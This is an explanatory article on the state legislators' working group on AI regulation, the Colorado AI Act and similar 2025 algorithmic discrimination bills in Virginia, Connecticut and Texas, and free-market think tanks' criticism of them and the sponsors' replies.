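# The free-market critique of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group and its copycat bills

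## The legislators' working group and the bills of 2025

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group (MAP-WG) is a network of U.S. state legislators who meet to learn about artificial intelligence and compare ideas for regulating it. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chairs it. For the 2025 legislative sessions, members in states as different as Connecticut, Virginia and Texas introduced bills against algorithmic discrimination. The term refers to unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. The bills shared much of their structure and vocabulary with the Colorado AI Act, enacted in May 2024. Free-market think tanks, led by the R Street Institute, called them "copycat bills" of Colorado's law and the European Union's AI Act, and said they would burden small firms to prevent harms that are already illegal.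 The sponsors answered that legislators who work together can spare companies conflicting state rules.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Many AI bills deal with one industry or one use, such as deepfakes in elections, but the algorithmic discrimination bills cover any business where software helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care.

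### How the working group began and how it worked

In an open letter published on December 12, 2024 by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the members say they began working together in 2022. The group was small at first. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces the Colorado law to a bipartisan workgroup of about 30 state lawmakers under the auspices of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data and technology policy. In April 2024, legislators from Alaska, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Texas and Virginia, among others, argued publicly for their proposals as a team. According to the Associated Press reporters Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024), in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes*, the legislators wanted to avoid inconsistent rules across state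 lines and presented the bills as a first step that legislatures could amend later.

By October 2024 the group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), which convened and administered it until withdrawing in February 2025 after criticism. Any state-level senator, representative or public official could join, as could their staff, so membership is weak evidence of a legislator's views. A steering committee chose the topics and agenda. Besides Maroney, it had six Democrats, three Republicans and an official of California's privacy agency. Among them were Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the Colorado AI Act, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and the Republican Giovanni Capriglione of Texas.

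Meetings alternated between open sessions, where outside experts spoke, and closed ones for lawmakers and their staff. All followed the Chatham House Rule, which here meant that participants kept the details of the conversation and individual views private. The consumer privacy group EPIC (2025) reported that its law fellow Kara Williams spoke to the lawmakers in January 2025, at their request, about the Connecticut and Texas bills. Williams urged them to add a private right of action, which lets individuals sue under a law instead of leaving enforcement to the attorney general. Connecticut's bill did not include one.

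It is harder to tell whether the group also served as a drafting body. Its own web page, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, said the group did not aim to advance particular policies, though individual members might file bills or release model drafts. *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination*, from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, reported that Maroney led regular video calls, that a consensus was forming around the core of the 2024 Colorado and Connecticut bills, and that members planned to introduce such bills in "at least a dozen or two states." Both accounts can be true, since the group as a body endorsed no text, but its most active members seem to have used it to settle on a common starting point. The closed sessions were confidential, so outsiders have to judge mainly by the bills.

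The December 2024 letter is the nearest thing to a joint program. Sixty-two legislators from 32 states signed it, including every legislator on the steering committee except Fiona McFarland of Florida. They expected little from Congress and set out three shared beliefs:

- Strong consumer privacy law should be the basis of state AI policy.
- People have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about their lives.
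- Systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure need the possibility of human oversight.

The signatories promised draft model bills by the beginning of January and virtual sessions for feedback. They added that a model bill from one member did not imply endorsement by any other member or by the steering committee. The beliefs in the letter are much looser than the bills that followed. They include neither a duty of care nor yearly assessments of AI systems, although the letter does cite Colorado's law as an example of what states had enacted in 2024.

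### The Colorado AI Act, by way of a job application

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) puts duties on developers, which build or substantially modify AI systems, and on deployers, which use high-risk ones. If a Denver company with 400 employees buys software that ranks job applicants, the vendor is the developer and the company is the deployer. The software might score the résumés of 200 Colorado residents who apply for one job, and a recruiter would then read the top 20.

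A system is high-risk if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, employment, a financial or lending service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service. A substantial factor is an AI output that assists in the decision and can change its outcome. The ranking qualifies, even though a recruiter is involved later, because nobody reads the application ranked 21st. The definition excludes software for a narrow procedural task. It also excludes spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, unless they make a consequential decision or become a substantial factor in one.

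The vendor must give the company documents that cover:

- the foreseeable uses of the software and its known harmful ones
- the type of data that went into training it
- its known limitations, including risks of discrimination
- how the vendor tested it and tried to reduce those risks
- how people should use and monitor it.

The vendor must also post a summary on its website or in a public inventory. If it learns that the software has caused algorithmic discrimination, or probably has, it has 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knows of. It does not have to disclose trade secrets.

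The company must have a risk management program and complete an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, its data, its risks of discrimination and the steps the company has taken against them. It must repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The company keeps the assessment in its files unless the attorney general asks for it, but must describe on its website which high-risk systems it uses and how it manages the risks. Lawyers call duties that apply before anyone has shown harm *ex ante* regulation, as opposed to liability after the event.

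Before the decision, the company must tell each applicant in plain language that it uses the system, what the system is for and how it works. It must then give everyone it rejects the principal reasons, including how far the software contributed, what data it used and where the data came from. If 200 people apply for one job, the company owes 199 such explanations. It must also let rejected applicants correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

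Besides these specific duties, both firms have a general duty to use reasonable care to protect residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act's definitions do not include "reasonable care," a phrase from negligence law that roughly means what a sensible firm would do in the same position. But a firm that complies with the specific duties, and with any rules the attorney general adds, gets a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care, so the attorney general has to prove that it did not. A biased ranking is therefore not automatically a breach of this duty. The rejected applicant keeps any claims under other discrimination law, and the presumption does not help the company against those claims.

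A violation of the Act is an unfair trade practice, and only the attorney general, not private parties, can sue over it. A firm has a defense if it finds a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixes it, and otherwise follows a recognized risk management framework. Unlike the bill's industry opponents, the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, opposed it as too weak because no outside body tests the software. Its representative Kjersten Forseth told Bedayn and colleagues that relying on self-reporting would give huge companies an "extra boot to push down on a worker or consumer."

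A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees can skip the risk management program, the impact assessment and the website statement. To qualify, it must not train the system on its own data, must use it as the developer intended, and must give consumers any suitable assessment the developer has supplied. It must still use reasonable care and send the notices, so a firm of 30 people with the same ranking software and the same 200 applicants would have to send 199 explanations.

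Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI bill "with reservations" on May 17, 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He asked industry and others to "fine tune" the bill's duties before they were due to begin on February 1, 2026. In a letter to legislators, he described a "complex compliance regime," a phrase quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, and urged them to improve the law significantly. He also objected that the Act regulates the results of using AI regardless of intent, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. He hoped for a national conversation. Congress can override state law, which is called federal preemption.

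### Three bills of 2025

*U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) shows that the phrase "substantial factor" first appeared in Maroney's 2024 Connecticut bill and that the Colorado AI Act took it from there. *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (MultiState, 2025) recounts how Maroney's bill passed the Connecticut Senate but stalled in the House when Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. California, Oklahoma, Virginia and Washington also had bills on AI in consequential decisions in 2024. According to MultiState, the 2025 bills shared three features: a standard of reasonable care, impact assessments, and notice to people when AI is a substantial factor in a decision about them.

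The hardest choice in that template was how large a part the AI must play in a decision before the law applies. Industry representatives told legislators that a low threshold would cover spreadsheets and scheduling tools. Civil rights groups replied that a high one would let a company escape the law by having a person rubber-stamp the machine's output. Rice and colleagues found that neither side was satisfied with "substantial factor," the middle option. All three sponsors kept the phrase in 2025 but narrowed its meaning, which moved their bills toward industry's position.

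The table compares three texts. The Virginia text is the version of the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) that both chambers passed, which the governor vetoed on March 24, 2025, according to the bill tracker Plural. The Connecticut text is the committee version of April 2025, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) explains it. The Texas text is the first version of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which Capriglione filed on December 23, 2024, and which was dead by June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *TX HB1709*.

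| | Virginia HB 2094 | Connecticut SB 2 | Texas HB 1709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and role in the group | Del. Michelle Maldonado (D), steering committee | Sen. James Maroney (D), chair | Rep. Giovanni Capriglione (R), steering committee |
| When AI is a "substantial factor" | It is the principal basis of the decision, without human review or meaningful consideration | It alters the outcome, and no person with authority to change the output meaningfully considered the data | It is likely to alter the outcome and weighs more than any other factor |
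| Small firms | No relief by size | Relief through a contract with the developer, whatever the firm's size | Exempt, under the federal definition of a small business |
| Time to fix a violation | 45 days, if the attorney general allows it | One-year grace period | 30 days |
| Main additions | Labels on synthetic content from high-risk systems; parole and probation decisions | Duties for makers of general-purpose models and for "integrators," who build others' systems into their products | Duties for distributors; bans on uses such as social scoring; a state AI council; a program for testing systems under relaxed rules |

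Under Virginia's bill, the employer in the Denver example could argue that the ranking was not covered because a recruiter seriously weighed the top 20 résumés. That argument is weaker for the 180 applicants whom the software screened out and no human considered. But the employer would owe those applicants an explanation only if the software had used personal data beyond what they had submitted. Connecticut's bill kept the explanation requirement but limited appeals to decisions based on inaccurate data. It also required a report to the attorney general only when discrimination had affected at least 1,000 consumers, a threshold absent from Colorado's law.

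It was unclear whether the Virginia and Texas bills covered job applicants. Both listed employment among the consequential decisions but defined "consumer" to exclude anyone acting in an employment context. The law firm Ogletree Deakins thought Virginia's bill might still cover hiring.

The Texas draft departed furthest from Colorado's law, looser in some ways and stricter in others. It exempted small businesses entirely but required larger deployers to suspend a non-compliant system immediately. Fines ran from $50,000 to $100,000 for each uncured violation and up to $200,000 for a banned use, while Virginia's penalties stopped at $1,000, or $10,000 for a willful violation. The Texas draft incorporated recommendations made to the Texas Legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, which Capriglione chaired, according to Industry Insider's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*.

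## The free-market case against the group and its bills

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute led the free-market opposition to these bills. On February 26, 2025, he testified against Connecticut's SB 2 before the General Law Committee, which Maroney co-chaired. On March 25, the day after Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094, he used the phrase "copycat bills" in an R Street article. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, made overlapping arguments that winter, as did the investor Joe Lonsdale and Connecticut's Yankee Institute.

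### A shared template

Thierer's March article describes the working group as an attempt to write a consensus bill on AI discrimination that legislators could reuse in many states. He counted such bills pending in about a dozen states, including California, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Mexico and New York. In late 2024, when Capriglione's Texas bill was still a draft, the R Street Institute had already pointed out that he sat on the group's steering committee and that the draft had much in common with Colorado's law.

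Ball reached the same view in a February 13, 2025 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He listed ten states where a similar bill had been filed or was on the way, and noted that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced one. He did not think so many similar bills could have appeared by chance.

The critics have good evidence of coordination, since the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had announced in its open letter that draft model bills were coming. It is harder to say why coordination is a fault, because free-market groups circulate templates too. R Street's 2024 article recommended a Model State AI Act from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses that writes model bills. The complaint therefore has to rest on what this template contained and when it spread.

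The timing argument is strong. Legislators were copying a law that no company had yet had to obey and that the governor who signed it wanted changed. On January 30, 2025, a Colorado task force on repairing the law reported agreement on only a handful of "relatively minor" changes. Its members still disagreed about the meaning of "substantial factor" and about the duty of care, two of the parts that other states were borrowing. Ball gave the example of an employer who pays a social media platform to promote a job listing, which the platform's algorithms then show mostly to young people. Ball said nobody really knew whether an AI system had been a substantial factor in a consequential decision in that case, or whether the employer owed an impact assessment.

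### The European connection

The EU AI Act sets duties by level of risk. Like the state bills, it singles out uses in areas such as employment, education and financial services. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks and give information to deployers, and some deployers must assess how the systems affect fundamental rights.

Ball's essay describes how this structure reached American legislatures. Academics, journalists and activists had worried about biased algorithms for years before ChatGPT, and the Biden administration took up the issue in its AI policy. When Congress failed to pass a federal privacy law, states passed their own, inspired by the EU's privacy regulation, and a profession of compliance specialists developed around the assessments those laws required. According to Ball, many of the same people then settled on a similar plan for AI, in which Europe would pass a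 comprehensive law and American states would follow with narrower, similarly structured laws.

Ball has good evidence that the bills borrowed from the EU. Virginia's exemptions from the high-risk category follow the EU's list almost word for word, and the Texas bill drew on the EU's list of banned uses. His evidence for a plan is weaker. He cites no meeting or document in which anyone agreed to one, and he concedes that it is impossible to say who led the creation of the bills. Thierer's March article also traces the bills to the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights."

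The European origin matters to the critics because they blame regulation for Europe's weak technology industry. Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, told Maroney's committee that America had 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies by market value and Europe had two. The gap is real, but a count of companies cannot show how much of it was caused by regulation rather than other factors, such as access to capital. The AI Act is too recent to have caused the gap, so the argument depends on Europe's older digital rules.

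Ball thought the American versions could turn out worse than the original on liability. Almost all of them exposed developers to negligence claims, while the EU had just backed away from its own AI liability proposal. The R Street Institute (2025) made a similar point on February 20, when it asked Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, to veto HB 2094 and warned that the bill did not clearly limit frivolous lawsuits. The risk varied by state, since only the attorney general could sue under Colorado's law and Connecticut's bill.

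### Duties before harm, for conduct already illegal

Thierer's main legal argument rests on the premise that discrimination is unlawful whatever tool a company uses. Connecticut and federal civil rights laws cover employment, housing and public accommodations, with no exception for AI. The state attorney general can also use consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive practices. In Thierer's view, SB 2 would add duties for companies that have harmed nobody, which he said treats innovators as guilty of hypothetical harms. He wanted the state to enforce its existing laws and supplement them if gaps appeared.

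Some of the best support for this premise comes from Democratic officials. FIRE's *AI is new — the laws that govern it don’t have to be* cites guidance from California, New Jersey, Oregon and Massachusetts on how existing law applies to AI. FIRE, a free-speech organization, had a different objection to the bills. It feared that a duty of reasonable care would push developers to cripple their models so they never produced anything a regulator might consider discriminatory.

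Ball acknowledged that algorithms can discriminate, and described hospital software that recommended less care for Black patients because its training data reflected lower past spending on them. But he argued that companies find many such faults in testing, that existing law can remedy those that surface later, and that the remaining benefit of the new duties is too small to justify their cost.

Discrimination by software can be hard to detect. A job applicant whom software ranks 21st usually cannot know why, and an attorney general needs some reason to investigate. Ball's point about testing depends on companies testing voluntarily. If most of them do, the bills add mainly paperwork, but if they do not, a ban on discrimination may go unenforced for lack of evidence.

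Two other statements weaken the critics' legal case. Thierer's March article claims that such rules require state officials to decide which AI innovations can go to market, but Colorado's law has no approval step, since companies assess their own systems. FIRE quotes Governor Polis's objection that the law departs from ordinary discrimination law by ignoring intent. If he is right, some of what the law covers was not already illegal.

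### Costs that favor large firms

Critics argue that compliance has a large fixed cost because a risk management program takes lawyers and engineers whether a company has 60 employees or 60,000. In his testimony, Thierer quoted an analyst at a venture capital firm who said that some startups have no full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers off product work. The firm had a stake in the outcome because it invests in startups, but small technology companies in Colorado had made the same complaint to legislators in 2024. Those companies also said that predicting the "foreseeable" risks of a general-purpose system was essentially impossible.

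Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and chairs the Cicero Institute, a policy group that works in many states, developed the point in a February op-ed for Fox News (2025). He relied on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central authority can gather the scattered knowledge needed to run a complex system. Lonsdale inferred that legislators who try to govern AI will fall back on vague mandates, which established companies can afford to navigate. He also relied on the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He therefore expected the largest technology companies to gain from rules that appear to restrain them, even if a bill exempts some startups.

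Lonsdale did not explain how an exempt firm would suffer, but the Colorado Act suggests one way. Its relief for firms with fewer than 50 employees applies only to deployers, so a ten-person startup that builds hiring software gets none because it is a developer.

Stigler's theory also implies that large companies should want the rules, but the evidence from the Connecticut hearing is mixed. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), Workday, a large maker of human resources software, supported SB 2's framework while asking for amendments. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, backed risk management programs and impact assessments. But the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill and estimated that it would cost about $224 million. Small firms were also split. Two local business associations asked for an exemption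 for small businesses, while two managers at VRSim, a small Connecticut company, supported the bill. One of them feared that without such rules a few giants would take over the industry.

The Yankee Institute went furthest in proposing an alternative. Its director of external affairs, Timothy Anop, told the committee that the market could regulate itself and cited companies and industries that had adopted their own frameworks. He wanted the state to recognize good practice and reward firms that followed it voluntarily. Small firms could decline to take part and avoid the fixed cost, but so could the careless firms that the sponsors most wanted to reach.

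Other groups at the hearing criticized the bill for different reasons. Hospitals opposed it and wanted an exemption for health care. The state conference of the NAACP opposed it unless legislators closed its loopholes. Consumer Reports and the ACLU of Connecticut would support it if legislators strengthened it. Consumer Reports asked for a private right of action, and the ACLU complained that companies would have to complete impact assessments but not fix any discrimination they found. The ACLU's objection is close to the free-market complaint about paperwork, but the ACLU wanted stricter duties, while Thierer wanted none.

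### The dispute over the Future of Privacy Forum

The Future of Privacy Forum organized the group's meetings, which made it the critics' main target. On January 24, 2025, Thierer used social media to ask the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, about its role in promoting the bills. Polonetsky replied that the Forum was a "neutral facilitator," according to the R Street Institute's extract from a news story, *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*.

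Ball's essay challenged that description three weeks later. He called the Forum and its working group the "proximate cause" of the bills' rapid spread, and noted that Forum staff had written op-eds broadly supporting the bills and that legislators had publicly thanked the staff. He also wrote that nearly all the big technology companies gave money, but he did not claim that they supported the bills.

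Lonsdale also wrote that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to the Forum over three fiscal years. He said the Forum had once advertised the grants as support for President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had since revoked. Lonsdale accused the Forum of drafting state bills to keep Biden's agenda alive. He cited public records for the grants, but no evidence that the Forum had drafted a bill or spent grant money on the group.

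Polonetsky replied on February 25 that the Future of Privacy Forum did not work to import European rules and agreed with Vice President Vance that the European model would not suit the United States. He said that over 90 percent of the Forum's funding came from the private sector, and that its federal grants supported work on privacy-enhancing technologies and cross-border data flows, not the working group. He also denied any part in the Texas bill, saying Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a well-known conservative group. He announced that the Forum would stop supporting the working group to protect its nonpartisan reputation. The funding figure answers Lonsdale's charge about federal money, but it does not allay the suspicion, which Lonsdale took from Stigler, that industry shapes its own regulation.

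The Forum's testimony on SB 2, for the February 26 hearing, complicates both sides' accounts. Tatiana Rice, its director of U.S. AI legislation, wrote that the bill was "significantly more expansive" than the version the Connecticut Senate had passed in 2024. She recommended a more targeted approach and suggested borrowing from Colorado's law and Virginia's bill. An organization pushing one text through the states would be unlikely to criticize the version sponsored by the group's own chair. But the two models Rice suggested were the ones R Street most disliked. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage*, she had also called the 2024 bill "groundbreaking" and looked forward to working further with Maroney to refine it. The Forum seems to have favored this type of regulation while disagreeing about its extent, so it was not neutral about the policy, though it may still have run the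 meetings fairly.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an inquiry on April 7. His letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), focused on two grants from February 2024, one from the National Science Foundation and one from the Department of Energy. The Forum's press release first presented them as advancing the White House's executive order on AI. After Trump revoked the order, the Forum changed the release's title to refer to privacy-enhancing technologies, and references to equity disappeared. Cruz cited an archived copy of the original, so this charge is well supported. The changes show that the Forum distanced itself from Biden's policy, but not that the money reached the working group. The title of the science foundation's award, for a research network on privacy-preserving data sharing, fits Polonetsky's account.

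The letter raised the link between the grants and the Forum's state work as a question, but Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, treated the link as settled. The release also called the Forum a "key player" in the Texas bill without giving evidence. Polonetsky had denied this six weeks earlier.

Cruz asked for the names of staff who had worked on the grants or with the group, a list of every meeting on AI since January 2024, and related documents, all by April 21. He does not appear to have published any findings. The day after the deadline, Maroney said the Forum had been "purely providing administrative support," according to Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025). He described the group as "on pause" until a new organization could convene it. FIRE had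 written in March that the group "broke down," but Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reported that the group's members were planning another meeting in July.

### From state bills to federal preemption

From the start, the critics wanted federal legislation as well as the defeat of individual state bills. In his March article, Thierer had already urged Congress to adopt a national framework and quoted Polis's request for a "cohesive federal approach." Ball thought Congress might lose its chance to act, arguing that once a state had its own AI law, its members of Congress would be reluctant to override it.

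In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Members of the working group started an open letter against it, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, a think tank analysis that opposed the administration's approach.

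Thierer then gave a House subcommittee a more detailed plan in September 2025. In his statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, he proposed that Congress override state rules for the most advanced AI models and the labs that build them. He also wanted Congress to bar states from requiring AI audits or algorithmic impact assessments to prevent discrimination, which would remove the central duty in the working group's bills. If such duties had to exist, he argued, they should be federal. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws. A standing federal working group would develop common definitions and standards.

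He argued for federal action partly because of the danger of dozens of conflicting definitions of terms such as "high risk" and "substantial factor." Six months earlier he had complained that the bills were copies. The two complaints are compatible, because the bills shared a structure but defined key terms differently. The Virginia, Connecticut and Texas bills each gave "substantial factor" a different meaning, so an employer in all three states would have had to apply three tests to the same software. But conflicting definitions are at least as much a reason for legislators to coordinate more closely as for them to regulate less.

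Free-market groups disagreed on how far Congress or the president should go. In late 2025, the R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* urged legislators to use the annual defense bill to create a federal framework, but that attempt also failed. President Trump ordered a review of state AI laws that December. In *Three Issues with the Trump Administration’s Proposed Preemption of State AI Laws*, written for the National Taxpayers Union, Nabil (2025) argued that the administration was going well beyond the problem by seeking to keep states from making AI rules even in fields they had long governed, without first deciding where the country needed national standards. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank in Maryland, wanted a federal framework that would replace state laws and avoid *ex ante* regulation.

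By early 2026, the R Street Institute had widened its criticism from one family of bills to state AI regulation in general. *AI Policy Contagion*, which it wrote with the American Consumer Institute, counted more than 1,500 state bills touching on AI. The paper put algorithmic discrimination bills at the top of its list of the ten worst ideas, ahead of chatbot rules and controls on algorithmic pricing. It used the word "contagion" to extend the copycat charge, arguing that legislators adopt one another's ideas before anyone has seen the results, then regret it. Colorado was the main example because its legislators had spent two years delaying their law and trying to scale it back. The state repealed and replaced the law in May 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

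The same article recommended ALEC's collection of model AI bills to state legislators. One type, the "right to compute" law, would require any state restriction on computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Montana had passed such a law, and four other states were considering one. By then, R Street was promoting a template it favored while it waited for Congress to act.

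However, it would not accept federal preemption on just any terms. In June 2026, press reports suggested that the White House might offer technology companies some preemption of state AI laws in return for their support of online safety bills. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*, Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow urged the companies to refuse.

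## The sponsors' replies and what became of their bills

The sponsors seldom answered the free-market groups by name. They mostly made their case to governors and legislative leaders who had raised similar objections, in committee hearings and interviews. They also made concessions. By June 2026, Texas, Connecticut and Colorado all had AI laws sponsored by members of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, but none required the yearly impact assessments in the original Colorado AI Act.

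### The case for acting early

Maroney's main economic argument was about trust. In February 2025 he said in CT Mirror, a Connecticut news site, that AI would not fully transform people's lives "until people feel safe." The critics thought regulation would slow adoption, while Maroney thought adoption depended on it. Consumer Reports (2025) offers good evidence of public unease, citing its own survey of 2,022 American adults, most of whom were uncomfortable with algorithms that help decide on loans, tenants or diagnoses.

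But unease does not seem to have slowed companies' use of AI. In *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025), the Connecticut Senate Democrats said that at least 80 percent of companies use AI in employment decisions and at least half of large landlords use it to screen tenants. Applicants rarely choose whether software screens them, so these figures support the case for protecting people more than the claim that distrust holds AI back.

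Maroney and Maldonado both thought legislators had left social media alone for too long, and they did not want to repeat that mistake with AI. Maroney said in Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill* that doing nothing about AI would be "legislative malpractice." The comparison with social media is imperfect because discrimination in hiring and lending was already illegal.

Maldonado responded to that objection in Pluribus News' *Q&A*, before Virginia's legislature voted. Asked why existing discrimination law was not enough, she said the choice was not "either-or" but "both-and." She compared the bill's duties to the quality assurance that software companies already do. If a hiring tool produces a shortlist with no women on it, she argued, the developer should find out why, although there may be an innocent explanation. This is a reasonable reply to Thierer's complaint that the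 bills treat innovators as guilty, because requiring a check does not presume that the tool is at fault. But it does not answer Ball's argument that companies already catch many faults in testing. Maldonado also rejected a product liability approach because the technology was "too new."

The sponsors did not seem embarrassed that their bills looked alike. Maldonado told Pluribus News that she expected similar bills in several states in 2025 and that the group might write model legislation on other issues. In Connecticut, Maroney faced leaders who were reluctant to act early. At the February 2025 hearing on SB 2, Daniel O'Keefe, Governor Ned Lamont's chief innovation officer, asked why a state with 1 percent of the U.S. population should be only the second to act. House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Democrat like Maroney and Lamont, thought Colorado's example was "not enough." According to CT Mirror,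 Maroney pointed to the bill Virginia had just passed and to others pending in Rhode Island, New York and Massachusetts. Thierer criticized the spread of similar bills, but it was Maroney's best answer to these leaders.

Lamont shared the sponsors' worry about conflicting state laws. They saw it as a reason to cooperate, but he was wary of any state acting alone. None of the four sponsors appears to have answered the charge of European influence, though Polonetsky had denied it.

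The most direct reply to Thierer came on May 14, 2025, after he and Kevin Frazier had urged Congress to override state AI laws. Maroney, Maldonado and Rodriguez co-wrote the reply, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, 2025). They argued that the real choice was between state laws and almost no law, because Congress was unlikely to pass anything comprehensive. They also thought regulation would not decide the race with China, since both countries were building similar models and China regulated AI more heavily. They criticized Frazier and Thierer for not estimating the cost of regulation, but their own answer, that it would be trivial for trillion-dollar companies, leaves out the small firms the free-market critics were most worried about. They also called Thierer's view the "Big Tech position," which blurs the difference between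 a free-market think tank and the industry.

### Virginia: too strict for the governor, too weak for consumer groups

Maldonado, a former technology lawyer, told a Senate committee that she had worked on HB 2094 with "tens and tens of stakeholders" for over a year. According to Andrews, in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*, she said that each had gotten some but not all of what they wanted. She had narrowed "substantial factor" and left out decisions on government services such as Medicaid and food assistance. Unlike Colorado's law, the bill did not make companies publish statements about their systems or inform consumers of an incident. Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia supported the amended version.

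The same compromises turned consumer groups against the bill. It covered only systems "specifically intended" to make consequential decisions autonomously or to be a substantial factor in them. Consumer Reports warned in its letter of February 11 that a developer could avoid the law by marketing its product as a mere assistant. A deployer could also decide for itself that the software was not the "principal basis" of its decisions and so owe no disclosures, which would leave the attorney general little chance of discovering a mistake. The letter cited research on New York City's law on hiring software, which was already in force and used similar language. The researchers found very low compliance and partly blamed the definition.

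Consumer Reports also objected to the duty of care and its accompanying presumption, because civil rights law prohibits discrimination outright. The group wanted to ban the sale and use of discriminatory tools and to make developers test for unequal effects before selling a product. Like Thierer, it compared the bill with existing discrimination law, but it found the bill too lenient. On February 16, EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America asked senators to cover workers and let individuals sue.

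The Virginia Senate passed HB 2094 by 21 votes to 19 on February 20, and the House agreed by 51 to 47. Republican Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24. He said in the *Governor's Veto* (2025) that many laws already protected consumers against discrimination, that a rigid framework could not keep up with a fast-moving industry, and that the burden would be "especially onerous" for smaller firms and startups without large legal departments. The last objection was stronger in Virginia than in Texas because HB 2094 had no exemption based on size.

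Youngkin's reasons closely match the R Street Institute's, but he did not mention Colorado, Europe or the working group. Like R Street, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, whose chief executive warned that Virginia could go from "an AI hub into a ghost town," had asked for a veto, according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025). The veto is therefore weak evidence of any one group's influence.

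EPIC's Kara Williams said the organization was "pleased to see it vetoed," according to EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025). Maldonado said she was disappointed. According to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025), she had offered to keep improving the bill before it took effect in July 2026 and had already promised to try again. The House sustained the veto on April 2.

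Democrats won full control of Virginia's government that November. Maldonado then said she would revive parts of HB 2094 for health care only, according to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*. She also conceded that industry did not yet have enough people who could audit AI systems. She does not appear to have filed that bill. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* lists two bills by her in 2026, one on chatbots and one on AI in mental health services, and neither became law.

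Another Democrat, Joshua Cole, filed a bill closer to what the consumer groups wanted. As introduced, HB 999 would have prohibited automated decisions that caused discrimination or an unlawful disparate impact, and required yearly bias assessments. A House committee approved an amended version 21 to 0 on February 10, 2026, according to VPAP's *HB999* (2026), a page on a Virginia politics tracker. An appropriations subcommittee shelved it the next day.

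By then federal pressure was affecting most AI bills in Virginia. President Trump's order of December 2025 threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and Virginia expected close to $1.5 billion. Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, said AI bills must not conflict with Trump's order, cost the state a significant amount or clash with Virginia's privacy law. Legislators whose bills failed mostly blamed the order, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026), but Hayes also thought many of the bills were premature. It is unclear which of these concerns, if any, stopped Cole's bill.

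### Texas: a different bill under the same name

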